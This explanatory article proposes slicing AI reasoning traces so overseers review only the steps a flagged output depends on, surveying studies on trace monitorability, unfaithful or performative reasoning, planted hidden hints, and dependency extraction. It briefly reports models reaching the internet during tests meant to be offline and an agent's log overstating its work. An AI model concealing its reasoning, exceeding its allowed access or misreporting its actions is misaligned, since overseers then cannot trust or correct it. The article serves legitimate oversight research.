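# Slicing AI reasoning traces to find the steps an overseer needs to check

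## Reasoning traces, flagged outputs and program slices

A reasoning trace is the text that an AI model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. The trace is divided into steps, each usually a sentence. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing first, can produce hundreds of steps. When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser, its trace also includes its tool calls and their results, and each action with its result counts as one step.

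*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that when AI systems "think" in human language, overseers can read their reasoning traces for the intent to misbehave, though they will still miss some misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Longer traces suit an automatic monitor better than a person, who needs more time to read them.

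Programmers have long had a similar problem. When a program prints a wrong number, only a few of its thousands of lines may have affected that number. Program slicing is a technique for finding those lines automatically. Applied to a reasoning trace, it would pick out the steps that a questionable answer or action depends on. A reviewer (a person, or another AI working on the overseer's behalf) would read only those steps.

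### Flagged outputs

A flagged output is an answer or action that a person or an automatic monitor has marked for review. For example, a user may complain about an answer. At AI companies, a separate model may later read transcripts of agents' work and mark what looks suspicious, and staff then judge whether it is a real concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with auditing systems before deployment and monitoring them during use. It also notes that AI systems are taking on longer tasks.

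The number of flagged outputs can be very large. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that should have had no connection. The first stage looked for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and it flagged 9.2 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the total, so about 2% were flagged. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have taken a person about 77 working years. Claude did the second stage instead, and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

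A minute is also far too short to check a whole trace. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace, and found that 1,171 of them made a checkable claim. They also gave nine experienced users a trace containing errors. Several complained that such traces are too long, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions.

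People who have the full log in front of them still miss things. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with a browser agent that displayed its steps at length. One task was to compute what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong result. In another task a participant read in the log that three items had gone into a shopping cart, and believed it. Only two had. (The participants were juggling three tasks at once, which is roughly how people who delegate work to an agent expect to use one.)

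*ARBOR* (2026) reviews the signals that earlier work used to find problems in a trace automatically, such as repeated phrases, rounds of solving after the first correct answer, and scores for single steps. None of these signals shows how a step depends on earlier ones, so a reviewer may learn that sentence 40 looks wrong without learning whether the answer depends on it.

### Slicing a program

Program slicing is the invention of the computer scientist Mark Weiser. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, had debugging in mind among other uses, and cites an earlier study in which experienced programmers turned out to slice programs in their heads while looking for faults. The following small program decides how much money a shop returns to a customer:

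```
1  read(price, units, days)
2  total := price * units
3  credit := total * 0.9
4  refund := 0
5  if days <= 30 then
6      refund := total
7  write(credit)
8  write(refund)
```

Suppose line 8 prints an amount that looks wrong. The slicing criterion specifies the point of interest as a pair (i, V), where i is a statement and V is a set of variables. Here the criterion is (8, {refund}).

One line has a data dependence on another if it uses a value that the other line set. Line 8 uses refund, which gets its value at line 6 or, if line 6 does not run, at line 4. Line 6 uses total, which comes from line 2. Line 2 uses price and units, which come from line 1. Line 4 uses no value from another line. Following these links back from line 8 gives lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

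Running those five lines alone would pay every customer in full, whatever the date, because they leave out the test at line 5. A line has a control dependence on a test if the test decides whether the line runs, and line 6 runs only when the test at line 5 succeeds. Line 5 therefore joins the slice. Its variable, days, depends on line 1, which is already included. The finished slice is lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Lines 3 and 7 are left out because they deal with store credit and don't affect the refund.

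Weiser turns this walk into an algorithm. Each statement n has a set REF(n) of variables whose values it uses and a set DEF(n) of variables whose values it changes. At the criterion, the relevant variables are those in V. Moving backwards, a variable is relevant just before statement n in either of two cases:

- n uses it to set a variable that is relevant just after n;
- it is relevant just after n, and n does not change it.

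A statement enters the slice if it sets a variable that is relevant immediately afterward. The algorithm then adds every branch statement that can decide whether some statement in the slice runs, treats the variables in that branch's test as new criteria, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. The algorithm always stops because a program has finitely many statements.

Weiser defines a slice separately from this method of finding one. A slice is an executable program made by deleting zero or more statements from the original, and it must behave like the original at the criterion. This means that, for every input on which the original halts, both programs must produce the same sequence of values for the variables in V, recorded each time just before statement i runs. If i was deleted, the slice's values are recorded just before the nearest later statement that remains.

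A slice of this kind, valid for every such input, is a static slice. The whole program is always a slice of itself (Weiser 1981), so the interesting slices are the much smaller ones, though no algorithm can always find the smallest. A slice can also skip statements in the middle of the program. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 statements each and merged slices that were nearly the same. The merged slices consisted of separate runs averaging about 12 consecutive statements.

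Debugging usually starts from one run that went wrong, so the programmer doesn't need a guarantee about every input. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) therefore introduced the dynamic slice, which preserves the program's behaviour for one given input. The slicing criterion consists of that input, an instruction at a particular position in the execution, and a set of variables. The method works on the trajectory, the list of instructions in the order the program executed them. To find where a value came from, it looks for the last instruction on that list that set the variable. It also links tests to the instructions they controlled in that run. If it keeps one execution of an instruction, it keeps all of them, so that a loop repeats as many times in the slice as in the original.

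For a customer who asks after 9 days, the dynamic slice of the refund program is lines 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8. Line 4 is left out because line 6 overwrote its zero. For a customer who asks after 37 days, the slice is only lines 4 and 8. Those two lines reproduce the printed zero, but the slice omits the test that denied the refund, because the only line that test controls never ran. The same thing happens in Korel and Laski's example, a 15-line sorting program run on the numbers 2 and 4 and sliced on the second number. The slice contains only the input and output lines, although a comparison in the middle of the program left the second number where it was.

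Korel and Laski also depart from Weiser by requiring the slice to contain the instruction named in the criterion, because in their experience a programmer can get lost without it. A reviewer of a trace would likewise want to see the flagged output next to the steps that led to it.

### A ten-step trace

A reasoning trace records one run, so it is closer to a trajectory than to a program. Because it has no variables or marked tests, "static" and "dynamic" have different meanings here. A static slice of a trace comes from reading its text, and a dynamic slice comes from changing steps and running the model again. The example below is an invented trace in which an agent handles a customer's refund request. The last column lists the earlier steps whose content each step uses.

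| Step | Text | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four units cost $120 each. | |
| 2 | The total is $480. | 1 |
| 3 | Refunds are allowed within 30 days. | |
| 4 | The purchase was on 3 March and today is 9 April. | |
| 5 | That is 27 days. | 4 |
| 6 | Perhaps offer store credit. | |
| 7 | Credit would be $432. | 2, 6 |
| 8 | The customer wants cash, so drop credit. | 6 |
| 9 | The request is in time. | 3, 5 |
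| 10 | Approve $480. | 2, 9 |

Step 5 is wrong. From 3 March to 9 April is 37 days, so the request is a week late and the agent should have refused it.

If the slicing criterion is the approval in step 10, the slice includes the total in step 2 and the finding in step 9, which the approval uses. Step 2 depends on step 1, step 9 on steps 3 and 5, and step 5 on step 4. Data dependence alone thus gives a slice of seven steps: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. The 30-day rule was a test in the program, but here it is an ordinary premise. Step 9 states the outcome of the test, and step 10 can use that statement like any other content.

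Control dependence adds steps 6 and 8 to the slice. Step 8 determines that the agent will pay in cash, though it supplies no figure or fact for the approval. Had it gone the other way, the trace might have ended in $432 of credit. Step 6 is included because step 8 responds to its proposal. The $432 in step 7 stays out because the choice depended on the customer's wish for cash, not on the amount.

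That leaves nine steps out of ten, so it saves little reading. The seven-step slice saves a little more. The saving could be much larger in a trace of 150 sentences with long detours, but there too it will depend on whether the choice to abandon a detour counts as something the answer depends on. Both slices contain the wrong step and the dates that show it is wrong, but the reviewer still has to count the days.

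### The case for slicing

The argument for giving reviewers slices in place of whole traces rests on five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The trace contains what determined the output. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Its authors cut traces off at steps they class as confabulated and at matched control steps from the same traces. The cut at a confabulated step more often left the final answer as correct as before, or improved it. That suggests many such steps came after the model had settled on its answer, and a step of that kind can read like support for an answer it did nothing to produce. On some harder tasks, though, the model's belief does shift partway through the trace.

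2. An overseer can recover the dependencies between steps. In a program they follow from the code, because each statement shows which variables it uses and sets. In a trace, somebody or some model has to judge that step 9 uses step 5.

3. The slice is much shorter than the trace. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs of web agents by hand. They judged that a reader needs about 25% of the steps to trace or verify the answer, or 3 steps out of 12 in an average run. Their rules excluded failed attempts from the start, so a slice that follows control dependence could well be longer.

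4. What the overseer needs lies in the slice. If the question is whether the answer is right, *ReasoningFlow* (2026) is encouraging: most of the errors in the traces it covers play no part in deriving the final answer. In a manual check of these unused errors, the model had switched to a different strategy in 40% of cases and had caught and corrected the error in another third. An overseer who is looking for bad intent has a different need. A harmful plan that the model considered and then dropped may matter a great deal, and a slice can leave it out.

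5. A reviewer who reads only the slice catches as much in less time. The other premises make this plausible, but only an experiment with reviewers can settle it.

### Tests of the whole procedure

No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure, in which a monitor flags an output, a tool computes the slice, and a person reaches a verdict from the slice alone.

Some systems trace a failure to its cause without a person. *SIRCA* (2026) looks for negative feedback in an agent's trace, which may include a user's later messages, and uses a language model and fixed rules to build a graph from there to the root cause. *FALAT* (2026) narrows its search from coarse to fine along dependency relations, because searching hundreds of steps directly can be inefficient and ineffective. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how the failure spread, and a language model then picks the decisive error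 from it. In one example, a web agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The model picks step 16, which matches the benchmark's label. These methods work much like slicing, but they start from a run that has already failed. The reviewer of a flagged output does not yet know whether anything is wrong, and must also be able to clear an output that has nothing wrong with it.

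Most studies with human reviewers have changed how the whole trace is displayed. Chen and colleagues built a display that links each step to its premises. One participant, a mathematics student, did the backward walk by hand, clicking on the answer to a 97-step trace and following the highlighted links to a subtraction in which the model had failed to reduce the thousands digit. The sixteen participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but the evaluation used only ratings and interviews and did not measure accuracy or time. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) measured both. Participants identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning and 66.1% of the time with plain text, and the difference in speed was not statistically significant. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues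 tested a redesigned display, twelve participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full test. Fourteen participants checked a web agent's answers, half of which were wrong, and corrected them where necessary. On some tasks they had a tool that selects the visited pages the answer was based on and reopens them as live pages with the evidence highlighted. On the others they had the full log and links to the sources. When participants ended with the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. They were correct in 82.1% of trials with the tool and 75.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent had been wrong, they reached the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with the tool and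 17 of 28 without, so they failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers even with the evidence selected for them. None of the answers were flagged. The full log also stayed available beside the selected pages, so nobody had to judge an answer from the selection alone.

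## What it means for one reasoning step to depend on another

The last column of the ten-step refund trace lists the earlier steps that each step uses. The word "uses" is clear enough for a program, but it can mean two things in a reasoning trace. Steps 3 and 5 (the 30-day rule and the count of days) give semantic support to step 9, which means they justify its finding that the request is in time. Step 9 may also have a behavioural dependence on them, which means the model would have written something else in its place if step 3 or step 5 had been missing. The two don't always coincide, so an overseer can't rely on reading alone to find the steps that influenced what the model wrote.

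### Semantic support

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) gives an exact definition of dependence between steps. The problem is q, the steps are A₁ to Aₙ, and the final answer is Y. q; S ⊢ Aᵢ means that the content of step Aᵢ follows from the problem together with the steps in the set S. The semantic support of Aᵢ, written σ(Aᵢ), is a set of earlier steps that is sufficient, meaning q; σ(Aᵢ) ⊢ Aᵢ, and minimal, meaning no proper subset of it is sufficient. The final answer's support, σ(Y), is defined in the same way.

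Arrows from the members of each support to the step they support make up the semantic reasoning graph. A step is off-path if no chain of arrows leads from it to Y. The steps that do reach Y are the static slice for the final answer. (In practice a language model reads the trace and lists the supports, and it can get them wrong.)

One of their examples gives the equation f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x for all real x and asks for f(0). Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote five steps:

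| Step | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 gives 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0 | none |
| 2 | x = 1 gives 2f(1) + 2f(2) = 1 | none |
| 3 | x = 2 gives f(2) + f(4) + f(0) + f(3) = 2 | none |
| 4 | x = −1 gives f(−1) + f(−2) + f(3) + f(0) = −1 | none |
| 5 | f(0) = −1/4 | 1, 2 |

Halving step 2 gives f(1) + f(2) = 1/2, and putting that into step 1 leaves 2f(0) = −1/2. The answer depends on step 5, which depends on steps 1 and 2. Nothing depends on steps 3 and 4, which take up 259 of the trace's 915 tokens (words or pieces of words).

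The first four steps have no support because each follows from the problem alone. The definition treats the problem as always available, so a sentence that restates it rarely supports anything. If the customer's message had given both dates, step 5 of the refund trace would follow from the message, and step 4 would drop out of the slice. A step can also have more than one minimal set. If a trace computes the same total twice, either computation can support a later step that uses the total, and the graph keeps only one of them.

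The definition is harder to apply to mistakes. Step 5 of the refund trace miscounts the days, so it doesn't follow from any set of earlier steps and, strictly speaking, has no support. This matters because flagged outputs will often contain a mistake. Liu and colleagues give their language model looser instructions, also telling it to include an earlier step if the later one actually uses its result. By that standard, step 4 supports step 5, as a reviewer would want.

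### Behavioural dependence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define dependence by deletion. Take a target sentence in a trace and delete one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place. Then have the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, the target depends on the deleted sentence. In symbols, with M for the model, q for the problem, and ≉ for "differs in meaning from":

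```
s_c → s_t   if and only if
M(q, s_1 ... s_(t-1))  ≉  M(q, s_1 ... s_(t-1) without s_c)
```

The test requires c < t − 1, which excludes the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if it were removed. This leaves a gap, since the sentence just before a claim is often its main premise. In the refund trace, the test could not establish whether the approval in step 10 depends on step 9.

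The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and excluded the ratings in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the second model on all of them.

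### Eighty readers and fifty questions

They then tested whether people can see these dependencies by reading. Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem and a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the start of the replacement sentence. The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which both solved all 15 problems used. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

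Participants picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scientific background, education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that the way participants read those traces led them away from the right sentence.

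One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Sentence | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | Restates the problem, including the 60 metres | B |
| 3 | The goal is the weekly total | |
| 4 | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C |
| 5 | "First, let's understand the components here." | D |
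| 6 | Three sprints a session, three sessions a week | |

The correct answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it is the only option that contains the figure. Without sentence 4, the model continued with "So first, maybe I should find ..." and did not restate the length of a sprint at that point. Deleting sentence 2 made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem. The target repeats part of the problem, so it needs no earlier sentence under the definition of semantic support, but under the deletion test it depends on sentence 4, a remark with no mathematical content.

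### What the deletion test picks up

Sentence 4 affected the topic of the next sentence, but the length of a sprint would have been 60 metres either way. Several other published questions are similar. In one about a dance class, the crucial sentence is "Let me calculate 25% of 16." The model divided 16 by 4 with that sentence and began multiplying by 0.25 without it, and both methods give 4. In another, the target sentence "Wait, is that right?" depends on the opening "Okay, let's see."

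So the low scores are good evidence that people cannot tell by reading which sentence influences the next one. They are weak evidence about whether people can find the premises of a claim, because the participants had a different task, and no evidence about what changes the final answer, because the model regenerated only one sentence each time. Always choosing the most probable token also adds some noise, because a trivial deletion can switch the model between two continuations that are almost equally likely.

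People did much better in a study that asked which step mattered most for the final answer. *GPO* (2025), which presents a training method that picks out critical steps, showed 50 college students five traces and had them choose among four steps for each. Between 44% and 88% chose the step that the method had marked, depending on the problem. Five problems are very few, and the other three options were random steps, so an important-looking step would have stood out.

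The difficulty of the problems also matters. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) call a step consequential if it shifts the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than ten percentage points, which they estimate by resampling the rest of the trace. Almost all responses on AIME, a much harder competition, contained at least one consequential step, while fewer did on GSM8K. When the model would reach the answer almost regardless of its reasoning, the answer depends little on the steps, so readers have little such dependence to find. A test on harder problems might favour readers more.

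Even on harder problems, however, reading a trace would not fully reveal dependence. Du and colleagues had language models judge which steps were consequential. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the estimates allowed. A judge trained for the task came fairly close to that score on traces with wrong answers but remained far below it on traces with right ones. One geometry trace illustrates the difficulty, with two steps in which the model wonders whether it has made an error. The first, about the problem setup, did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second, about one point's coordinates, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

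Deleting single sentences also misses a dependence when the model can find the same information elsewhere. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) intervened on one step at a time and found little effect. They attributed this to redundancy, since the model could still recover the right answer from other steps. A question about sheep shows the same problem on a small scale. Most participants chose the sentence that says Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but deleting it had no effect because the model repeats that fact just before the target.

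Changing a step can reveal a dependence that deleting it would hide. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, look up chains of made-up facts, and altered the result it had written at one step. The prompt still contained the correct fact, but in 88% of cases the model continued from the altered result to the answer it implied. The figure was 77% when they altered the model's internal activations at that step instead of the text, so editing text may overstate how much the answer normally depends on the step. Similarly, deleting James's 60 metres changes nothing, but changing it to 80 could change the total.

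*ReasoningFlow* compares the two kinds of dependence on traces from the model QwQ-32B working on AIME problems. Its graph links steps by their role in the text, including planning and checking as well as inference. The behavioural score measures how much the model's predictions for a later step change when one step is hidden from it. This score was not significantly better at finding the graph's links than picking the nearest earlier steps. The mismatch therefore also occurs on harder problems, and readers' mistakes don't fully explain it.

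### How much dependence the text explains

The two kinds of dependence still overlap, and Liu and colleagues measure by how much. They compare the model's predictions for the same step when it is given the problem and all the earlier steps, the problem and only the step's semantic support, or the problem alone.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are the same. For each step i, with sums running over the tokens in the step:

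```
explained part:  D2(i) = Σ KL( support only ‖ no earlier steps )
remainder:       D1(i) = Σ KL( all earlier steps ‖ support only )
```

The explained part is large if the support alone makes the step much more predictable, and the remainder is large if the rest of the trace still shifts the predictions once the model has the support. On average over traces, the two parts add up to all the information that the earlier steps give the model about step i. When both parts are summed over all steps and the answer, the remainder's share of the total is D1/(D1 + D2), which Liu and colleagues call unfaithfulness.

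A short trace illustrates the numbers. The problem is to find the area enclosed by the circle x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1, which has radius 5.

| Step | Support | Explained part | Remainder | Remainder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rearrange the equation | none | 0 | 0 | |
| 2. Complete the square | 1 | 63.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 3. Find the radius | 2 | 25.0 | 3.77 | 13.1% |
| 4. Compute the area | 3 | 39.8 | 2.77 | 6.5% |
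| Answer: 25π | 4 | 4.17 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| Whole trace | | 133 | 6.54 | 4.7% |

Step 2 has no remainder because the only step before it, step 1, is its support. Step 3 needs only the completed square, but the model's predictions for step 3 still change somewhat when step 1 is also included in the context.

For Qwen3-30B, the remainder averaged about 18% on MATH, a set of competition problems; 20% on the harder Omni-MATH-2; and 26% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. A reader could therefore in principle find the links that account for most of the measured dependence. The remainder was only 3% to 5% for the final answer alone.

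These figures probably make ordinary traces look better than they are, because the model had to write numbered steps, each with a stated goal, some reasoning and a result. When it wrote freely and another model divided the text into steps afterwards, the remainder on MATH was about 28% for the whole trace and 9% for the answer. Not all of the remainder is concealed reasoning, because earlier steps can also affect the notation and phrasing of later ones, and the score counts every shift in the predicted words.

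### Hidden hints

To see whether the score responds to reasoning that a model conceals, Liu and colleagues planted hints. They first collected the model's normal response to each problem. They then gave it the problem again with some private information, which it could use but was not to mention. In one version an expert endorsed the model's original answer. In another the model received an outline of its original solution. The remainder's share, in percent, changed as follows:

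| | Whole trace: no hint | Endorsed answer | Outline | Answer alone: no hint | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

The endorsed answer raised the score where the model states its answer, and the outline raised it over the whole trace. One would expect this pattern, though the outline's effect was only about one percentage point on the two mathematics sets. In a third version, an expert declared the original answer wrong. For the problems where the model then changed its answer, the average score rose on all three sets, but the rise on MATH was smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

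The score detects a hint only indirectly, because it compares predictions made with more and fewer earlier steps, and the hint is not a step. The score is a ratio, so it can also rise when the explained part shrinks. This can happen when a model already has the answer, because the step that supports the answer may then improve the model's predictions less.

The circle problem is the most informative case for slicing. When the prompt included the endorsed answer, the model again wrote four valid steps with the same chain of supports, but the remainder for the answer rose from almost nothing to 12.5%. A static slice would contain the same four steps with or without the hint.

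### Removing the off-path steps

Many traces had no off-path steps. In those that did, these steps made up about 23% of the tokens on MATH, 18% on Omni-MATH-2 and 27% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On a separate set of MATH problems, the share was about 6% across all traces, including those with no off-path steps. A slice that cuts the reading by 6% is hardly worth computing, but these traces were short because the model was told to use three to ten major steps where possible. That left little room for the long detours that fill the traces of reasoning models.

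Liu and colleagues also deleted every off-path step and had the models write their final answers again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Qwen3-4B lost 3.3 points and Ministral-3-8B lost 1.3.

This result is reassuring mainly about the model's ability to get from the remaining steps to the final answer. Those steps usually include one that already states the answer, as step 5 does in the f(0) example, so the model has little to do except copy it. The models also did not have to write the remaining steps again without the removed ones, so the test would not reveal whether a dead end had prompted the approach that worked. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

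### Which kind a reviewer wants

A reviewer who is checking whether an answer is right should follow semantic support. If the steps in the support are true and the answer follows from them, the answer is right, however the model came to write it. The area of the circle, for example, is 25π whether the model worked it out or got it from an expert. If one of the steps is false, the trace has not established the answer. A slice built from deletions would serve this reviewer badly, because it would include "let me break this down step by step" and could leave out a premise that the model stated twice.

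To learn why the model gave its answer, however, the reviewer needs to look at behavioural dependence. Suppose the company wants to know why the refund agent approved a late request. The semantic slice leads to the miscount in step 5, but the agent might have approved the request anyway, perhaps because the customer was insistent. The reviewer can test this by changing step 5 to "That is 37 days" and letting the agent continue. If it now refuses, the miscount explains the approval. If it still approves, correcting its arithmetic will not prevent the next late refund.

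The result of a test like this depends a good deal on what counts as a change. Levy and colleagues looked for a change in the next sentence, and much of what they found concerned the order in which the model addressed things. For a flagged output, only a change in the answer or action itself should count. After an edit, the agent might word step 9 differently and still approve the refund, and the reviewer could ignore the new wording.

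Even a correct list of behavioural dependencies may not explain how a model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a reasoning trace is better thought of as stored state, which the model reads back to continue its computation, than as an account of that computation. They compare it to a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is calculated from all the earlier ones. After writing 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the program writes 42. It needs all five earlier numbers, so deleting any of them would change the result, but they don't show the formula that connects them. The program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. A reviewer would then see 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, followed by the answer 42. The deletion test would still find the dependence, but reading the numbers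 would give the reviewer no hint of why it was there.

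## Static slicing: finding dependencies by reading the trace

A static slice of a program covers every possible run, while a dynamic slice covers only one. A trace already records a single run, so for traces, static slicing means reading the text and dynamic slicing means re-running the model. Static slicing therefore still works when the overseer no longer has access to the model.

A conventional program slicer follows every data and control dependence it finds in the code, so in principle it includes too much rather than too little, and a programmer can ignore whatever it leaves out. An overseer can't safely ignore what a static slice of a trace leaves out, because a person or a model has to judge each link and may overlook one. The slice also follows only semantic support, so even a perfect slice can omit a step that influenced what the model wrote.

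### The procedure

1. Divide the trace into steps and choose the slicing criterion.
2. For each step, ask a language model which earlier steps are its premises.
3. Draw an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. The result is the dependency graph.
4. Walk backwards from the criterion, collecting its premises, then their premises, and so on.

The last part is a simple loop:

```
slice := {criterion}
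to_do := {criterion}
while to_do is not empty:
    take a step s out of to_do
    for each premise p of s:
        if p is not in slice:
            add p to slice and to to_do
```

When the criterion is the approval in step 10 of the refund trace, the loop collects steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the same seven that data dependence alone gave.

The number of calls to the language model depends on how one asks for the premises. Asking step by step ("which earlier steps does step 9 rely on?") takes one call for every step after the first, or nine calls for the ten steps here. Asking pair by pair ("is step 5 a premise of step 9?") takes one call for each pair, or 45 calls. For n steps, the totals are n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2. A trace of 156 sentences, the average in Chen and colleagues' sample, would need 155 calls step by step or 12,090 pair by pair.

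An overseer who wants only one slice can skip some of these calls by asking for a step's premises only when the walk reaches that step. In the refund trace, the walk never reaches steps 6, 7 and 8, which leaves six calls at one per step, or 27 at one per pair of steps. The saving would be larger in a trace with long detours.

A model can also list all the links in one call, as in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026). To filter the links, they generate five traces for the same problem and weight each link in each trace by the model's stated confidence and the overlap in wording between the two steps. They average each link's weights over the five traces and discard links that score below 0.3. A link that appears in only one trace can score at most 0.2, so they always discard it. This suits their purpose, which is to compose a better trace out of several, but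 it would be a bad way to review a flagged output, because a faulty inference may well appear in only one trace.

### How well models find premises

The most detailed measurements come from Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They define the premises of a step sᵢ as a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions. Here F equals 1 if one can verify the step from the steps given, and 0 otherwise:

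```
verifiability:  F(s_i | P_i) = 1
minimality:     F(s_i | P_i without s_j) = 0   for every s_j in P_i
```

In the refund trace, the premises of step 9 are steps 3 and 5, because nobody could check that the request is in time without both the 30-day rule and the count of days. Verifiability requires only that the premises settle whether a step is correct, so the definition also covers mistakes, which Liu and colleagues' semantic support does not. For example, step 5 miscounts the days as 27, and the two dates in step 4 are enough to show that this is wrong, so step 4 is a premise of step 5.

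To test extraction, they collected 607 solutions to maths problems from four datasets. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, wrote the solutions. About a third had correct answers and a third had wrong ones. For the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4o planted an error in a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. Several models then listed the premises of each step, with these results in percent (precision / recall):

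| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 / 94 | 69 / 90 | 71 / 92 | 75 / 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 / 98 | 70 / 97 | 71 / 97 | 73 / 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 / 89 | 51 / 82 | 55 / 80 | 54 / 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 / 64 | 56 / 60 | 63 / 73 | 56 / 62 |

On MATH, GPT-4o missed about one premise in ten, and about three in ten of those it listed did not belong. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall, because a missing premise can stop someone from verifying a step, while an extra one does not. But an extra premise also makes a slice longer, because it brings its own premises with it.

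Results are likely to be worse on the traces that reasoning models write, for two reasons. First, the solutions averaged only 7.3 steps, and their longest chain of dependencies averaged about six, so the previous step was usually a good guess for what a step depended on. Second, the reference answers came from a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which could make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4o. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found discrepancies in four, typically because o1-preview had listed extra premises.

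Asking pair by pair lowered precision. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's precision fell from 89% to 75% while its recall rose from 94% to 99%. On solutions with planted errors, both fell, with recall dropping from 95% to 79%. Precision fell partly because models often marked indirect premises as direct. That mistake matters when checking a step against its immediate premises, but it does no harm to a slice. Suppose the model marks the dates in step 4 as directly supporting the approval in step 10. Step 4 is already in the slice through steps 5 and 9, so the slice stays the same. The extra arrow might even help, because it would keep step 4 in the slice if the model missed the link from step 5 to step 9.

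### Checking a step against its premises alone

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether a model finds more errors when it sees less of the solution. In the baseline, the model classified each step after reading everything up to it. In their method, the model checked each step's arithmetic by looking at that step alone, and checked its logic against its premises. They then applied a fixed rule to the graph, marking an "accumulation error" wherever a step was sound in itself but had a faulty premise. In the refund trace, step 5 would count as a mathematical error and steps 9 and 10 as accumulation errors.

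They report that accuracy rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 69% to 80% on GSM8K and from 67% to 76% on MATH, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60% to 55% on MATH.

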